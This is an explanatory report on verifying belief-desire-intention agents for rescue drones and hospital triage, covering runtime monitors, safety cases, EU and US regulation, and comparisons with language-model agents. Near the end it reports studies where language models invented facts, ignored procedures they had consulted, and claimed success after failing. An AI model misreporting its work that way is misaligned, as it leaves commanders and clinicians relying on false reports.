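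*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes that the agent also query such a model during operation, to compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing one. A drone could do this when deciding whether to hover or go home, but it would need the result before it had to decide.

### Monitors for assumptions that fail

The proof about the repaired drone no longer applies if one of its assumptions fails during a flight. A runtime monitor can detect this failure. It is a separate component that watches a running system and reports or blocks violations of a stated property. The Safe-ROS agent acts as a runtime monitor for the robot's navigation software. The survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues lists RV-BIP, a tool that generates monitors for robots from formal descriptions.

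For the drone, the monitors might look like this:

| Assumption | What the monitor watches | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | Whether the tablet acknowledges it within five seconds | Store the location and treat the link as lost |
| The drone can reach base | Whether the remaining charge covers the flight home, with a margin for wind | Send the drone home while it can still arrive |
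| The base has a link | A regular signal that the base broadcasts | Fly to another landing site that has one |

The first row needs a time limit for the same reason as the bushfire criteria that used "eventually". The responses also need checking. If a monitor only gives the agent a new goal of flying home, that goal may compete with an existing intention to hover. The Safe-ROS orchestrator avoids this by replacing the other commands.

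Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, suggest building some monitoring into the agent. Each action would have a description of its expected effects, which the agent would compare with what it perceives. An action that keeps failing would go from "functional" to "suspect" and then to "deprecated", after which the agent would look for a replacement. For example, if "fly towards base" repeatedly takes twice as long as expected, a motor may be wearing out.

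This is a position paper with no working system, and its monitoring procedure needs more detail. The procedure compares an action's expected and actual effects while the action is still in progress. That works for a limit on time or energy, but as written, the procedure would treat a drone halfway home as a failure because it has not yet reached base. The researchers also assume that all the reports the agent receives are correct, but if the battery gauge is wrong, a monitor that reads the same gauge will be wrong too.

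### A verified team in a simulated disaster

Most of these examples have a single agent and no people. Konios and Goncharov's *Designing and Verifying Computational Models for Human-agent Teamwork in Future Cities* combines formal verification with human–agent teamwork after a disaster. They added drones and rescue robots to the RoboCup Rescue Simulator and simulated earthquakes and fires on maps of Kobe and San Francisco. The drones look for trapped civilians, a police agent assigns tasks, and the robots clear debris from the roads. The agents negotiate how to divide the work based on numerical priorities, and the researchers don't present them as BDI agents.

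The researchers modelled this teamwork as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as actions occur. A token in the place "civilian detected", for instance, can move on when a drone broadcasts the location. They then checked nine properties with a tool called Charlie, and the model satisfied all of them. The properties included:

- The team never reaches a state where nobody can act.
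- Every detected civilian eventually enters the queue of tasks.
- Every robot that gets a task eventually reaches its target.
- Once a robot arrives, it eventually clears the road.

Konios and Goncharov report that the team found civilians 35% faster than manual coordination did, reduced responders' exposure to risk by 25%, and made evacuation 20% more efficient. In Kobe, drones found over 80% of the trapped civilians in central districts within 10 time steps, compared with about 40% for ground police alone.

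These gains can't easily be attributed to verification. The verified team had drones and the ground police did not, so the team might have found people faster even with poor coordination. A fair test would compare it with the same drones and robots running without the check. The researchers don't report such a comparison, the number of simulation runs, or how much the results varied between runs. They say the check prevents unsafe plans from being carried out, but they don't describe any plan it rejected.

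Some of the properties describe an ideal world. In the net, every robot reaches its target and every road gets cleared, so the net evidently leaves out failures that can happen to a real robot, such as getting stuck on the way or meeting rubble it can't move. The proof also covers only the net, not the simulator's program, so the claim that the system will behave correctly on all possible execution paths is too strong.

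One of the formulas is also weaker than its explanation in English. According to the explanation, negotiation must succeed before any assignment is made. But the shortened formula in the paper requires only that negotiation eventually succeeds when there is a task and a free resource, so a team that sent out a robot first and negotiated afterwards would satisfy it. An emergency manager who read only the English would wrongly think that the order had been verified.

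The evidence on teamwork with people is even weaker. The design lets a human override the agents and ask for reasons, but the researchers report no human participants. The study shows how a developer could check the rules of a rescue team for deadlocks and neglected tasks. It does not show whether an incident commander could work with that team, which exercises like the Swiss ones could test.

### When a proof no longer applies

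Every property of the drone starts from what the drone believes. Suppose its camera software recognises 80% of the people on roofs. The drone forms no belief about the others, so the property about casualties doesn't require it to report them. With the invented figures above, the commander would hear about 0.8 × 0.974, or 78%, of the people in the drone's path, even if the property always held under its assumptions. Benjumea and colleagues mention a related risk, that the software may translate sensor readings into the wrong beliefs. The camera therefore needs its own tests.

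Larger agents can also have too many states to check. Each additional yes-or-no percept doubles the number of possible combinations per cycle. If one drone has 10,000 states, two drones can have up to 100 million combined states and three up to a trillion. Archibald and colleagues expect that checking several agents together in the obvious way would quickly become infeasible. Developers can leave out details or check agents separately, but they may miss something that matters. For example, if the model lets the link drop only while the drone is searching, the check would miss the conflict between hovering and returning. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues say that most approaches cover only a subset of the possible environments, and propose including external changes in the check.

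A proof also applies only to the plans the agent had at the time. Suppose a drone nearly runs out of power on its way home, and the fire service asks for a fifth plan that sends the drone straight back to base if it sees a casualty when the link is down and the battery is below 15%. The four verified plans are unchanged, but the new plan and Plan 4 now both apply in that situation. If the agent picks the new one, it flies home without storing the location, and the casualty goes unreported again.

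A developer can rerun the checker after each such change, but this is harder if the agent changes its own plans during a flight. Stringer and colleagues want agents to learn new descriptions of their actions when old ones stop working, then patch their plans and verify them again with AJPF. They hope to identify cases where the whole system wouldn't need rechecking, such as when a new action has the same effects as the one it replaces. But they say nobody can currently verify the learning algorithms directly. They advise that learning from failure may be unsuitable for autonomous drones, and that a controlled stop would be safer.

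## Standards, safety cases and regulatory approval

A proof about the flood-search drone covers only its decisions. A fire service also needs evidence about the camera, the battery, the radio link and the crew, and an outside authority may have to agree before the drone flies. A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

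### How a safety case works

The developer starts with the hazards, the ways the system could lead to harm. For each hazard, the developer claims that the risk is acceptably low, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that a nurse is always on duty. If an assumption is false, the claims that depend on it lose their support, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

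*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 82 works on assurance cases, a broader term than safety cases that also covers concerns such as security. The review found that assurance cases were most common in transport, energy, medicine and the military. Developers often draw them as diagrams, but a neat diagram can still contain a bad argument, so someone other than the author should check it for gaps.

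### A safety case for a triage agent

DAISY, the rule-based system tried at Scarborough Hospital, suggests possible illnesses to a clinician. Suppose a similar agent also decides each patient's place in the queue. The main claim in its safety case might be that the agent is acceptably safe for adult walk-in patients at one hospital, as long as a nurse watches the waiting room and can move anyone up the queue. The worst hazard is that someone with a life-threatening illness waits too long.

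| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The program applies its rules correctly to the information it receives | Formal proof | The hospital runs the version that the developer verified |
| Patients can enter their symptoms correctly | User test with people of different ages, languages and disabilities | Real patients in pain manage as well as the people in the test |
| The nurse notices when the agent ranks someone too low | User test with deliberate mistakes | The nurse is no busier than during the test |
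| The rules rarely miss a serious illness | Clinical study | Future patients are similar to those in the study |

DAISY's rule can miss meningitis in a patient whose beta blockers keep their pulse low. A proof would confirm that the program always follows this rule, and a user test might show that the patient found the touchscreen easy to use. A clinical study could reveal the problem, but only if such a patient took part.

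The study would also have to be very large. To show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1% of patients with a particular illness, the study would need 299 people with that illness, and the agent would have to miss none of them, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If one patient in 200 has the illness, the hospital would have to recruit about 60,000 people.

None of this evidence covers a new disease, people who leave because they can't work the screen, or a winter night when the department is too crowded for the nurse to watch the waiting room. The safety case should list gaps like these and give a response to each, such as returning to ordinary triage when the queue passes a certain length.

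### Combining different kinds of evidence

Thirty people attended the Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems workshop in June 2024. In their report on the workshop, Farrell and colleagues say combining the results of different verification techniques is still an open problem. They ask whether some techniques deserve more confidence than others, whether anyone can calculate an overall level of confidence, and whether techniques applied to different parts of a system check the same property.

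The triage agent has this last problem. In the proof, a result is "correct" if it follows the rules, but in the clinical study it must match the patient's actual illness. An agent could follow the rules in 100% of cases and identify the illness in 80%, and averaging the two figures would be meaningless.

Different kinds of evidence can improve each other. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that hands table legs to a person and must check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and the results of each helped them correct the models or requirements used in the others. In another project, on a robot arm for catching space debris, some requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but experiments exposed the limits of the real hardware. A safety case should therefore record where results conflicted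 and how the developers responded.

### What a certifier would examine

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers because each needs a different kind of examination. The drone examples here are invented.

| Layer | Example for a drone | What a certifier would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: direct responses to the surroundings | Staying level in a gust | Tests, simulations and mathematical analysis of the controls |
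| Rules: required behaviour in normal situations | Keeping out of a helicopter's landing area | Whether decisions obey the written rules, using methods such as model checking and runtime monitors |
| Principles: choices in situations where no rule fits or a rule may have to give way | Crossing the landing area to avoid falling on a crowd | The order of priorities, by verifying explicit reasoning or by testing difficult scenarios |

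BDI agents suit the upper two layers because a certifier can examine why an agent acted as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have a false belief about the limit, or it may be speeding to avoid an accident, and a certifier would want to treat these cases differently.

They suggest that a certifier decide what to check by starting with the licence a person needs for the same job. The certifier lists what the licence tests and decides how to test it in software. A written exam, for instance, would show little about a program that can memorise all the answers. The certifier must also list abilities that nobody tests because people are assumed to have them. No rule tells a pilot to check that the plane still has both wings, but an autopilot may not notice a missing wing unless someone has designed it to. Similarly, a triage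 nurse would see a patient collapse in the waiting room, but an agent with only a touchscreen would not.

Regulators would also have to specify how much work the system must do. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all the planes. A search drone that never takes off would likewise be safe but useless.

The principles layer is the hardest to certify. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it and left open what counts as a good decision. A certifier could verify that a drone puts lives before property, but this wouldn't settle how long the drone should stay with one person while ten others wait. Their seven examples range from a robot vacuum cleaner to a self-driving car and don't include triage or disaster response. The closest example is unmanned aircraft, for which earlier researchers had verified an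 agent against some of the Rules of the Air.

### Standards and what has changed since 2020

Standards are documents, usually written by expert panels, that give guidance on showing compliance. Regulators may rely on them, but Fisher and colleagues note that many standards are never used by any regulator. They also found that most existing standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty. Approval processes often assumed that developers could list every hazard beforehand and that the list would never change.

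Several of the standards they discuss are relevant to rescue and medical agents:

- IEEE 7001 describes measurable levels of transparency, so that an assessor can test how well people can find out what a system did and why.
- IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, meaning how a system limits harm when something goes wrong.
- IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on managing the risks of medical electrical equipment that has some autonomy.

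A BDI agent's trace could help it meet a transparency standard. Fail-safe design depends more on the situation. A triage agent, for example, can safely stop working only if a nurse is there to take over.

In 2020, IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 were still in development. Farrell and colleagues now list IEEE 7009 as an existing standard and say a further part is on the way. Michael Fisher took part in their workshop, but their report mentions no regulator that has adopted the three-layer framework. They say that existing standards still don't suit adaptive, learning systems in open environments. They also place broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away, though this is the workshop's judgement and isn't based on regulators' plans.

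### Restricted operating conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work reliably. Farrell and colleagues find that most autonomous systems in use have strict limits on their surroundings, their functions or the people they deal with. The clearest successes are in places such as closed factories and warehouses. Farrell and colleagues consider such limits a sensible way to make a system safe and certifiable, but warn that a badly designed limit can make a system safe only by removing most of its autonomy.

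For the flood-search drone, the operating domain might be winds below 10 metres a second, clear air and no other aircraft nearby. These limits would make approval easier, but floods often come with storms, so the drone might have to stay on the ground when people need it most. If the weather worsens during a flight, the drone has to return before the wind exceeds the limit. A fire service should compare the proposed limits with the weather during past floods before it buys the drone.

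### A fire-fighting drone that still needs approval

One of the workshop's case studies is a drone that looks for a fire on the wall of a building, flies close and sprays it. The drone is a DJI M600 with a depth camera, a thermal camera, a water pump and a nozzle that can turn in two directions. One computer does most of the processing, and a small separate controller runs the pump and nozzle.

The developers modelled the software and the physical drone in two related notations, RoboChart and RoboSim, and generated simulations from the models. They also generated tests automatically and compared the drone's behaviour with the models' predictions. The method is fairly rigorous, but Farrell and colleagues say the drone is still far from unrestricted use. Its settings are simplified, its perception is uncertain, and nobody has settled how to assure the machine learning in its sensors or how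 to get operational approval.

An approver would want to know how often the drone mistakes a hot air vent for a fire, and what it does if someone opens a window while it is spraying. The pump could also block while the main computer still holds the belief that water is flowing. The drone could then follow its procedure correctly and fly away while the wall is still burning. Comparing the drone with its model would not reveal this problem unless the model or the tests included a blocked pump.

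A group at the workshop gave the case studies rough scores for the properties they needed to satisfy, such as safety, security and fairness. The drone's scores were lower than a self-driving car's because its surroundings and actions were more limited. The group calls the scores subjective, and the drone's would presumably rise if it flew above a residential street.

### The EU AI Act: dispatch and triage

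Of the AI systems it permits, the EU's AI Act places the strictest requirements on those it calls high-risk. A system can qualify because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, include classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or deciding their priority, and triaging emergency patients.

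The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of where the boundaries lie:

| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | High-risk |
| Recommends how to allocate staff to contain a wildfire | High-risk |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their temperatures, using data from robots or drones | On the list but exempt, because it only organises facts |
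| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords without classifying the calls | Not on the list |
| Forecasts which areas may flood, without any link to dispatch | Not on the list |

A system isn't exempt just because a person makes the final decision. AIDA, the Rotterdam fire service's planned decision aid, would probably be high-risk because it is meant to predict which vehicles to send. The flood-search drone might be exempt if it only reported where people were, but probably not if it ranked them by urgency. None of the Commission's examples covers a drone that decides for itself which person to stay with.

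Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer who thinks a listed system isn't high-risk must document the reasons before selling it and must register it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

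The Act may apply to BDI agents even if people write their plans by hand. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But the amended Act's list of AI types for assessment bodies includes symbolic AI and expert systems, and a BDI agent that reasons from its beliefs could well count as one of these.

The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

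### Medical devices in the EU and the United States

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 already applies to software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. According to the Commission's draft, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, emergency triage systems may be medical devices if they meet this definition. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that such tools would have to comply with both the Regulation and the AI Act. An agent that suggests possible illnesses, as DAISY does, would probably fall under both laws if its developers offered it in the EU.

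Under the device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an independent "notified body" must assess it. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop treatment systems are in class III, which would include the agent that adjusts a patient's insulin by itself. Where the AI Act also applies, the developer follows the medical-device procedure, which must then include the Act's requirements.

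US law exempts some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that acquires signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
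- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Readable rules could help with the last condition, though a nurse with one minute per patient may not have time to review them. Whether DAISY would meet the first condition may depend on how the FDA treats its readings of vital signs. The insulin agent can't use the exemption because it changes the treatment itself, so its maker would normally need the FDA's permission before selling it.

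### Permission to fly

EU drone rules divide flights into open, specific and certified categories by risk. A small drone that stays low and within its pilot's sight can usually fly in the open category without individual permission. Flying beyond the pilot's sight generally requires authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on the operator's risk assessment.

However, the underlying EU aviation regulation does not cover firefighting or search and rescue by public authorities under a state's control, unless the state chooses to apply it. A fire service may therefore have to follow national rules, while a company testing the same drone before selling it usually has to follow EU rules. The AI Act adds little for AI covered by aviation product law, because most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to those products.

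The main US rule for small drones dates from 2016. According to Fisher and colleagues, it certifies remote human operators and limits drones to flights within sight, in daylight or twilight. The US regulator has since allowed night flights under certain conditions. Certifying a human pilot doesn't establish whether an agent would make good decisions on its own.

### Duties of developers and users

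The AI Act divides the work between a system's developer and the organisation that uses it. These are some of the main duties for a high-risk system:

| Developer | Hospital or emergency service |
|---|---|
| Manage the risks and document the design | Follow the instructions for use |
| Make it possible for people to oversee the system | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Make the system record events automatically | Keep the records it controls for at least six months |
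| Complete a conformity assessment before sale | If it is a public authority, assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a listed system |
| Monitor the system in use and report serious incidents | Watch for problems, tell the developer and stop using the system if it may be dangerous |

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, describes the assessment of fundamental rights. For a fire service, this assessment could include checking whether a dispatch system neglects people who aren't in official databases.

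If a dispatch system isn't also a regulated product, its developer can carry out the conformity assessment without an independent body. A hospital or fire service that wants an independent review of the safety case may therefore have to require one in its contract.

In the United States, most duties under device law also fall on the manufacturer. Hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, but usually only to the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury.

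### Whether regulators reward formal proof

Railways come closest to requiring formal proof. Fisher and colleagues say developers of safety-critical railway software have to apply known best practices, including formal methods. Because of the cost, developers formally verify only the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods at all but its lowest safety level. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of the objectives for aircraft software.

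The AI Act does not require formal proof, but it presumes that a system complies if its developer follows the relevant harmonised standards, so a future standard could encourage formal proof by accepting it as evidence. For now, hand-written agents have a smaller advantage, which is that the Act's rules on data quality apply only to their test data because they have no training data. The US exemption for decision support similarly favours software whose reasoning a clinician can review, with or without formal proof.

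An approver may also care less about proof than about the overall design. Farrell and colleagues say that the safety and control systems of a nuclear inspection robot must be physically separate and independent. In the Safe-ROS prototype, these systems share a scanner and a computer, so it would not meet this requirement even if every proof about its agent were perfect.

### When an update needs new approval

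Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. US law also lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

These rules could suit BDI agents. A developer might ask an assessor to approve a range of battery thresholds, provided the agent passes model checking after each change. Theorem provers, which check mathematical proofs, can also reuse an old proof, so that a person only has to repair the parts a change has broken. A clinical study is harder to rerun. If a hospital changes the meningitis rule to allow for beta blockers, a checker may confirm within minutes that the program still applies its rules correctly, but the hospital would still need medical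 evidence that the new rule is better.

The hospital may also take on the developer's legal duties, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. The original developer must then supply technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes. Systems like DAISY are attractive partly because doctors can edit their rules, but a hospital should find out which edits would make it responsible for the whole system.

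Systems already in use when the new requirements take effect must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, a fire service with an older dispatch system could have a reason to put off a safety improvement, because the change might require the whole system to meet the new requirements.

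## Belief-desire-intention agents compared with language-model agents

BDI agents have some advantages when a fire service or hospital needs approval, but few organisations use them. Researchers have worked on BDI languages for over thirty years, yet Logan, who works on them himself, describes their impact on applications as minimal (*Future Directions in Agent Programming*).

### Why BDI languages are little used

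Logan cites two studies of software that uses agents, both over a decade old. Winikoff looked at applications presented at a leading agents conference in 2010 and 2012 and found that they didn't need goal-based agents. In a 2014 survey, Müller and Fischer found that 82% of mature applications were mainly about coordinating several agents and only 10% clearly used a BDI platform. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes current interest in agents as the greatest since the late 1990s, but that interest is mostly in language models.

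Logan's explanation is that BDI languages leave too much work to the programmer. They match prewritten plans to the situation and offer some help when a plan fails. The programmer has to write the rest, including the code that chooses between applicable plans, handles deadlines, decides when to give up on a goal, and selects which intention to advance next. The flood-search drone's conflict between hovering and returning is a problem of this last kind. A developer who has to solve such problems anyway may well prefer to use Python.

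Logan's group has a method that would solve this problem automatically. The agent runs many partly random simulations of how it could continue its intentions, then picks the plan and step that give the best results. This takes a few milliseconds per cycle. For the drone, the simulations should show that alternating between hovering and returning achieves neither goal. But a fire officer could no longer work out the drone's choice from its plans alone, because the choice would also depend on the simulations.

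Writing the plans also takes a lot of work, since the programmer has to anticipate every situation. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, call this the main limitation of BDI agents, though they accept that it makes the agents easier to predict and control. Learning could help a little. In some research systems, the agent records when each plan succeeded or failed and uses the record to choose between plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys such work, but Logan says the popular platforms had not built this kind of research into their core features.

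The documented uses of BDI agents are quite varied:

| Use | What the agent controlled or decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Detecting faults in the manoeuvring thrusters | Early application |
| OASIS, Sydney airport | The landing order of aircraft | Under test in 1995 |
| Daimler | Steps in business processes | Built for the company and tested in ten scenarios |
| Robot logistics contests | Robots moving goods in a model factory | First and second places for systems based on the Procedural Reasoning System |
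| Bushfire evacuation simulator | The behaviour of simulated residents | Emergency services trialled it |

None of these agents flew a rescue drone or treated a patient.

Companies also limit what language-model agents may do. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software development. On a six-level maturity scale, the practices in production were at levels 1 to 3. Participants at four companies described more advanced capabilities, but these were still experimental. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of the same field, found that industrial adoption depended on restricting the component that acts to a fixed set of actions. A BDI agent has the same restriction, because it can take only the actions in its plans.

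### Evidence from a clinic and a simulated disaster

In Boston, 100 patients chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic agent, before their appointments and could describe their problems in their own words. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's possible diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care clinicians, although AMIE had no access to medical records. Its diagnoses were also highly accurate against final diagnoses that tests had established.

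Developers using BDI plans for the same job would have to foresee every complaint and every way a patient might describe it. DAISY, the rule-based triage system, avoids part of this problem by asking fixed questions, but missing rules still caused some of its errors.

The physicians who watched the chats never had to stop one, but 100 chats are too few to show that dangerous ones are very rare. If 3% of chats were dangerous enough to stop, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). AMIE also only advised clinicians, so the study provides no evidence about a language model that changes a patient's treatment by itself.

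The evidence on disaster response is much weaker. In Konios and Goncharov's earthquake simulation, the agents divided the work by numerical priorities, so the results don't show whether BDI agents or language models work better. A better test would put each kind of agent in charge of the same simulated drones, give both the same confused radio reports, and include situations that neither agent's developers had prepared for.

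### A comparison in a ship's engine room

In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) directly compared six language models with OntoAgent, their own symbolic system, on another safety-related task. Like a BDI agent, OntoAgent has explicit goals and hand-written procedures, and checks each step's conditions before carrying it out, though it is not strictly one.

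In a simulated ship, a mechanic tells a robot that an engine is overheating. The robot suggests causes, checks the service log and fetches a new thermostat. Before setting off, it should know what the thermostat looks like and where to find it. It can then use a "search" command, which stops the robot automatically when it finds the part, or a "waypoint" command, which relies on the language model to stop the robot in time.

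The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. Each replaced OntoAgent in five trials with only its own knowledge, and in five more where it could look up OntoAgent's procedures in plain English. This gave 30 trials in each condition:

| Measure | Models alone | Models with procedures | OntoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved before checking what to fetch and where | 100% | 60% | 0% |
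| Invented features of the thermostat | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| Invented facts per trial in the diagnosis | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Chose the search command | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% | 100% |

The models chose the wrong command in 15 trials and never recovered. In seven of these, they got stuck in a loop, and in four they reported success without finding the part.

OntoAgent's perfect scores are less impressive because its behaviour was the reference for judging the models and it already had procedures for this task. The experiment didn't include a fault for which OntoAgent had no procedure, so it didn't test how the two approaches compare on an unfamiliar problem.

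The measures also differ in importance. With the procedures, the models moved too early in 18 trials and completed the task in 25, so they did both in at least 13 trials. Moving early may do little harm when fetching a thermostat, but it could be fatal when fetching one of two similar drugs.

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the models' failures come from their architecture rather than a lack of knowledge. However, two of the six models stopped inventing features once they had the procedures, which suggests that the problem varies between models. Five trials per model are too few to show that these two no longer have it.

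The researchers say that writing the procedures in English took about as much effort and expertise as preparing OntoAgent's knowledge. A fire service that chooses a language model to avoid writing plans may therefore end up writing instructions for the model that contain much the same material.

### Recognising an impossible task

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models could plan under strict rules. The study used 50 tasks described in ordinary English, ten of which were impossible. Software checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task. Each task was given to four language models, with nine ways of prompting or organising them, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

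In one version, the model had to write a complete plan in advance, and the best combination solved 78% of the possible tasks. In the other, the agent acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but an action that broke the rules ended the attempt, and the best result was 40%.

In the second version, the agents acted far more often than they inspected the situation, and most of their failures came from taking an action the rules didn't allow. This version should have been no harder, because an agent could read the task, write the same complete plan and carry it out, with enough steps left to inspect the situation before each action.

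The systems recognised an impossible task in under 10% of attempts. For the flood-search drone, this might mean reaching a distant roof and returning on a nearly empty battery. The commander needs to know before the drone sets off that it can't do this, so that a boat can go instead.

A BDI agent without an applicable plan gives up immediately. This is safer than inventing a bad plan, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible. A BDI agent would have solved none of the study's tasks unless somebody had written plans for it or connected it to a planner. Some of the language models tested were fairly old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The choice of model made more difference than the prompting or organisation, so newer models could do considerably better.

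A language model can be too slow even when it chooses correctly. In *From Language to Action*, a 2026 study of simulated robots, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded every time on two tasks but took between 30 and 150 seconds per request. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel between 450 metres and 2.25 kilometres in that time. Models in the study could also report success after failing, so a drone's report that it has searched a street should come with independent evidence, such as its recorded position and video.

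### How the two approaches meet users' needs

The table compares a BDI agent that has hand-written plans with an agent in which a language model chooses each action:

| Need | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can work out many choices from the plans, if they know how it chooses between intentions | People mostly have to run it, and a new model may behave differently |
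| User validation | Users can read the plans and test them, but may not notice what is missing | Users can read its instructions and test it, but it may not follow the instructions |
| Explanation | Its trace contains the beliefs and plan behind a decision | It can answer follow-up questions fluently, but its account may not match the real cause |
| Formal assurance | A model checker can cover all its decisions under stated assumptions | Proofs can cover the limits around it more easily than its choices |
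| Unfamiliar cases | It has no useful response without an applicable plan | It may find a good response or invent a bad one |

When users validate a BDI agent, they read the same program that the agent runs. In the ship trials, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the procedure for fetching a part in 80% of trials but never followed it, so users could have read and approved that procedure without learning how the robot would behave.

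Cautious language can also mislead a commander into trusting a report. With the procedures, the models expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials, up from 43%, but they invented just as many facts.

For formal assurance, it is often more practical to check what the model is allowed to do, for example by giving it access to only a few tools. Software outside the model should enforce any limits a developer sets, since the model may not follow instructions. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. In all four fields, they found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring, and inadequate human oversight.

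### Hybrids: the model proposes, rules decide

A hybrid agent uses a language model for the open-ended part of a job and explicit rules for the decision to act. Suppose a caller says, "There's an old man on the chemist's roof in Mill Lane." A hybrid could deal with this in five steps:

1. The language model turns the sentence into a statement that the agent's plans can use, such as "casualty reported at 14 Mill Lane".
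2. Ordinary software checks that the address exists, that it is in the search area, and that the model is allowed to add this kind of belief.
3. The BDI agent adds the belief and looks for an applicable plan, such as flying there to look.
4. The agent carries out the plan one step at a time.
5. A separate monitor blocks any command that breaks a fixed limit, such as entering a helicopter's landing area.

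*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents a tool that can add conversation to existing BDI agents without changing their source code. The tool compares a message with the agent's beliefs and plans, finds the closest match, and fills in the details. But the closest match may be wrong. If the agent has a plan for people on roofs but none for people in trees, the tool might treat a report of someone in a tree as a report of someone on a roof.

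Another design lets the language model suggest a course of action. In an example from *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, an electric vehicle's battery overheats. The model suggests a cause and some steps to take, and other software checks these against known faults and limits, then simulates the risk. If the risk is too high, the system may reduce the vehicle's power, because this command is approved in advance and reversible. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person. The example is a design without test results. Under similar limits, a drone might hover for two minutes on the model's suggestion but need a person's approval to drop its only life raft.

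A language model can also take over part of a BDI agent's reasoning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and plan conditions are written in ordinary language and a language model judges whether the beliefs satisfy each condition. This makes the plans easier to write, but the agent may choose the wrong plan even if all its beliefs are true, because the model has to interpret conditions such as "enough battery to stay" instead of checking a fixed threshold such as "at least 30%".

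### A test of generated plans

Ciatto and colleagues tried letting language models write new BDI plans while the agent was running. Their agent had to reach a place called "home" on a grid with obstacles, and it started without any plans. When it had no plan for its goal, it sent the model its goals, beliefs and possible actions, with descriptions in English. The model could invent new subgoals but not new actions. Ordinary software then turned the model's answer into plans and added them to the agent.

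A good set of plans for this task is short. The agent stops if it is home, moves toward home if home is visible, and otherwise moves in a random free direction and tries again.

The researchers ran the test five times with each of four models. The table shows averages per run, with an expert's plans for comparison. General plans are those that would work for other places as well as home.

| Author of the plans | Runs that reached home | General plans | Existing goals or beliefs misused |
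|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
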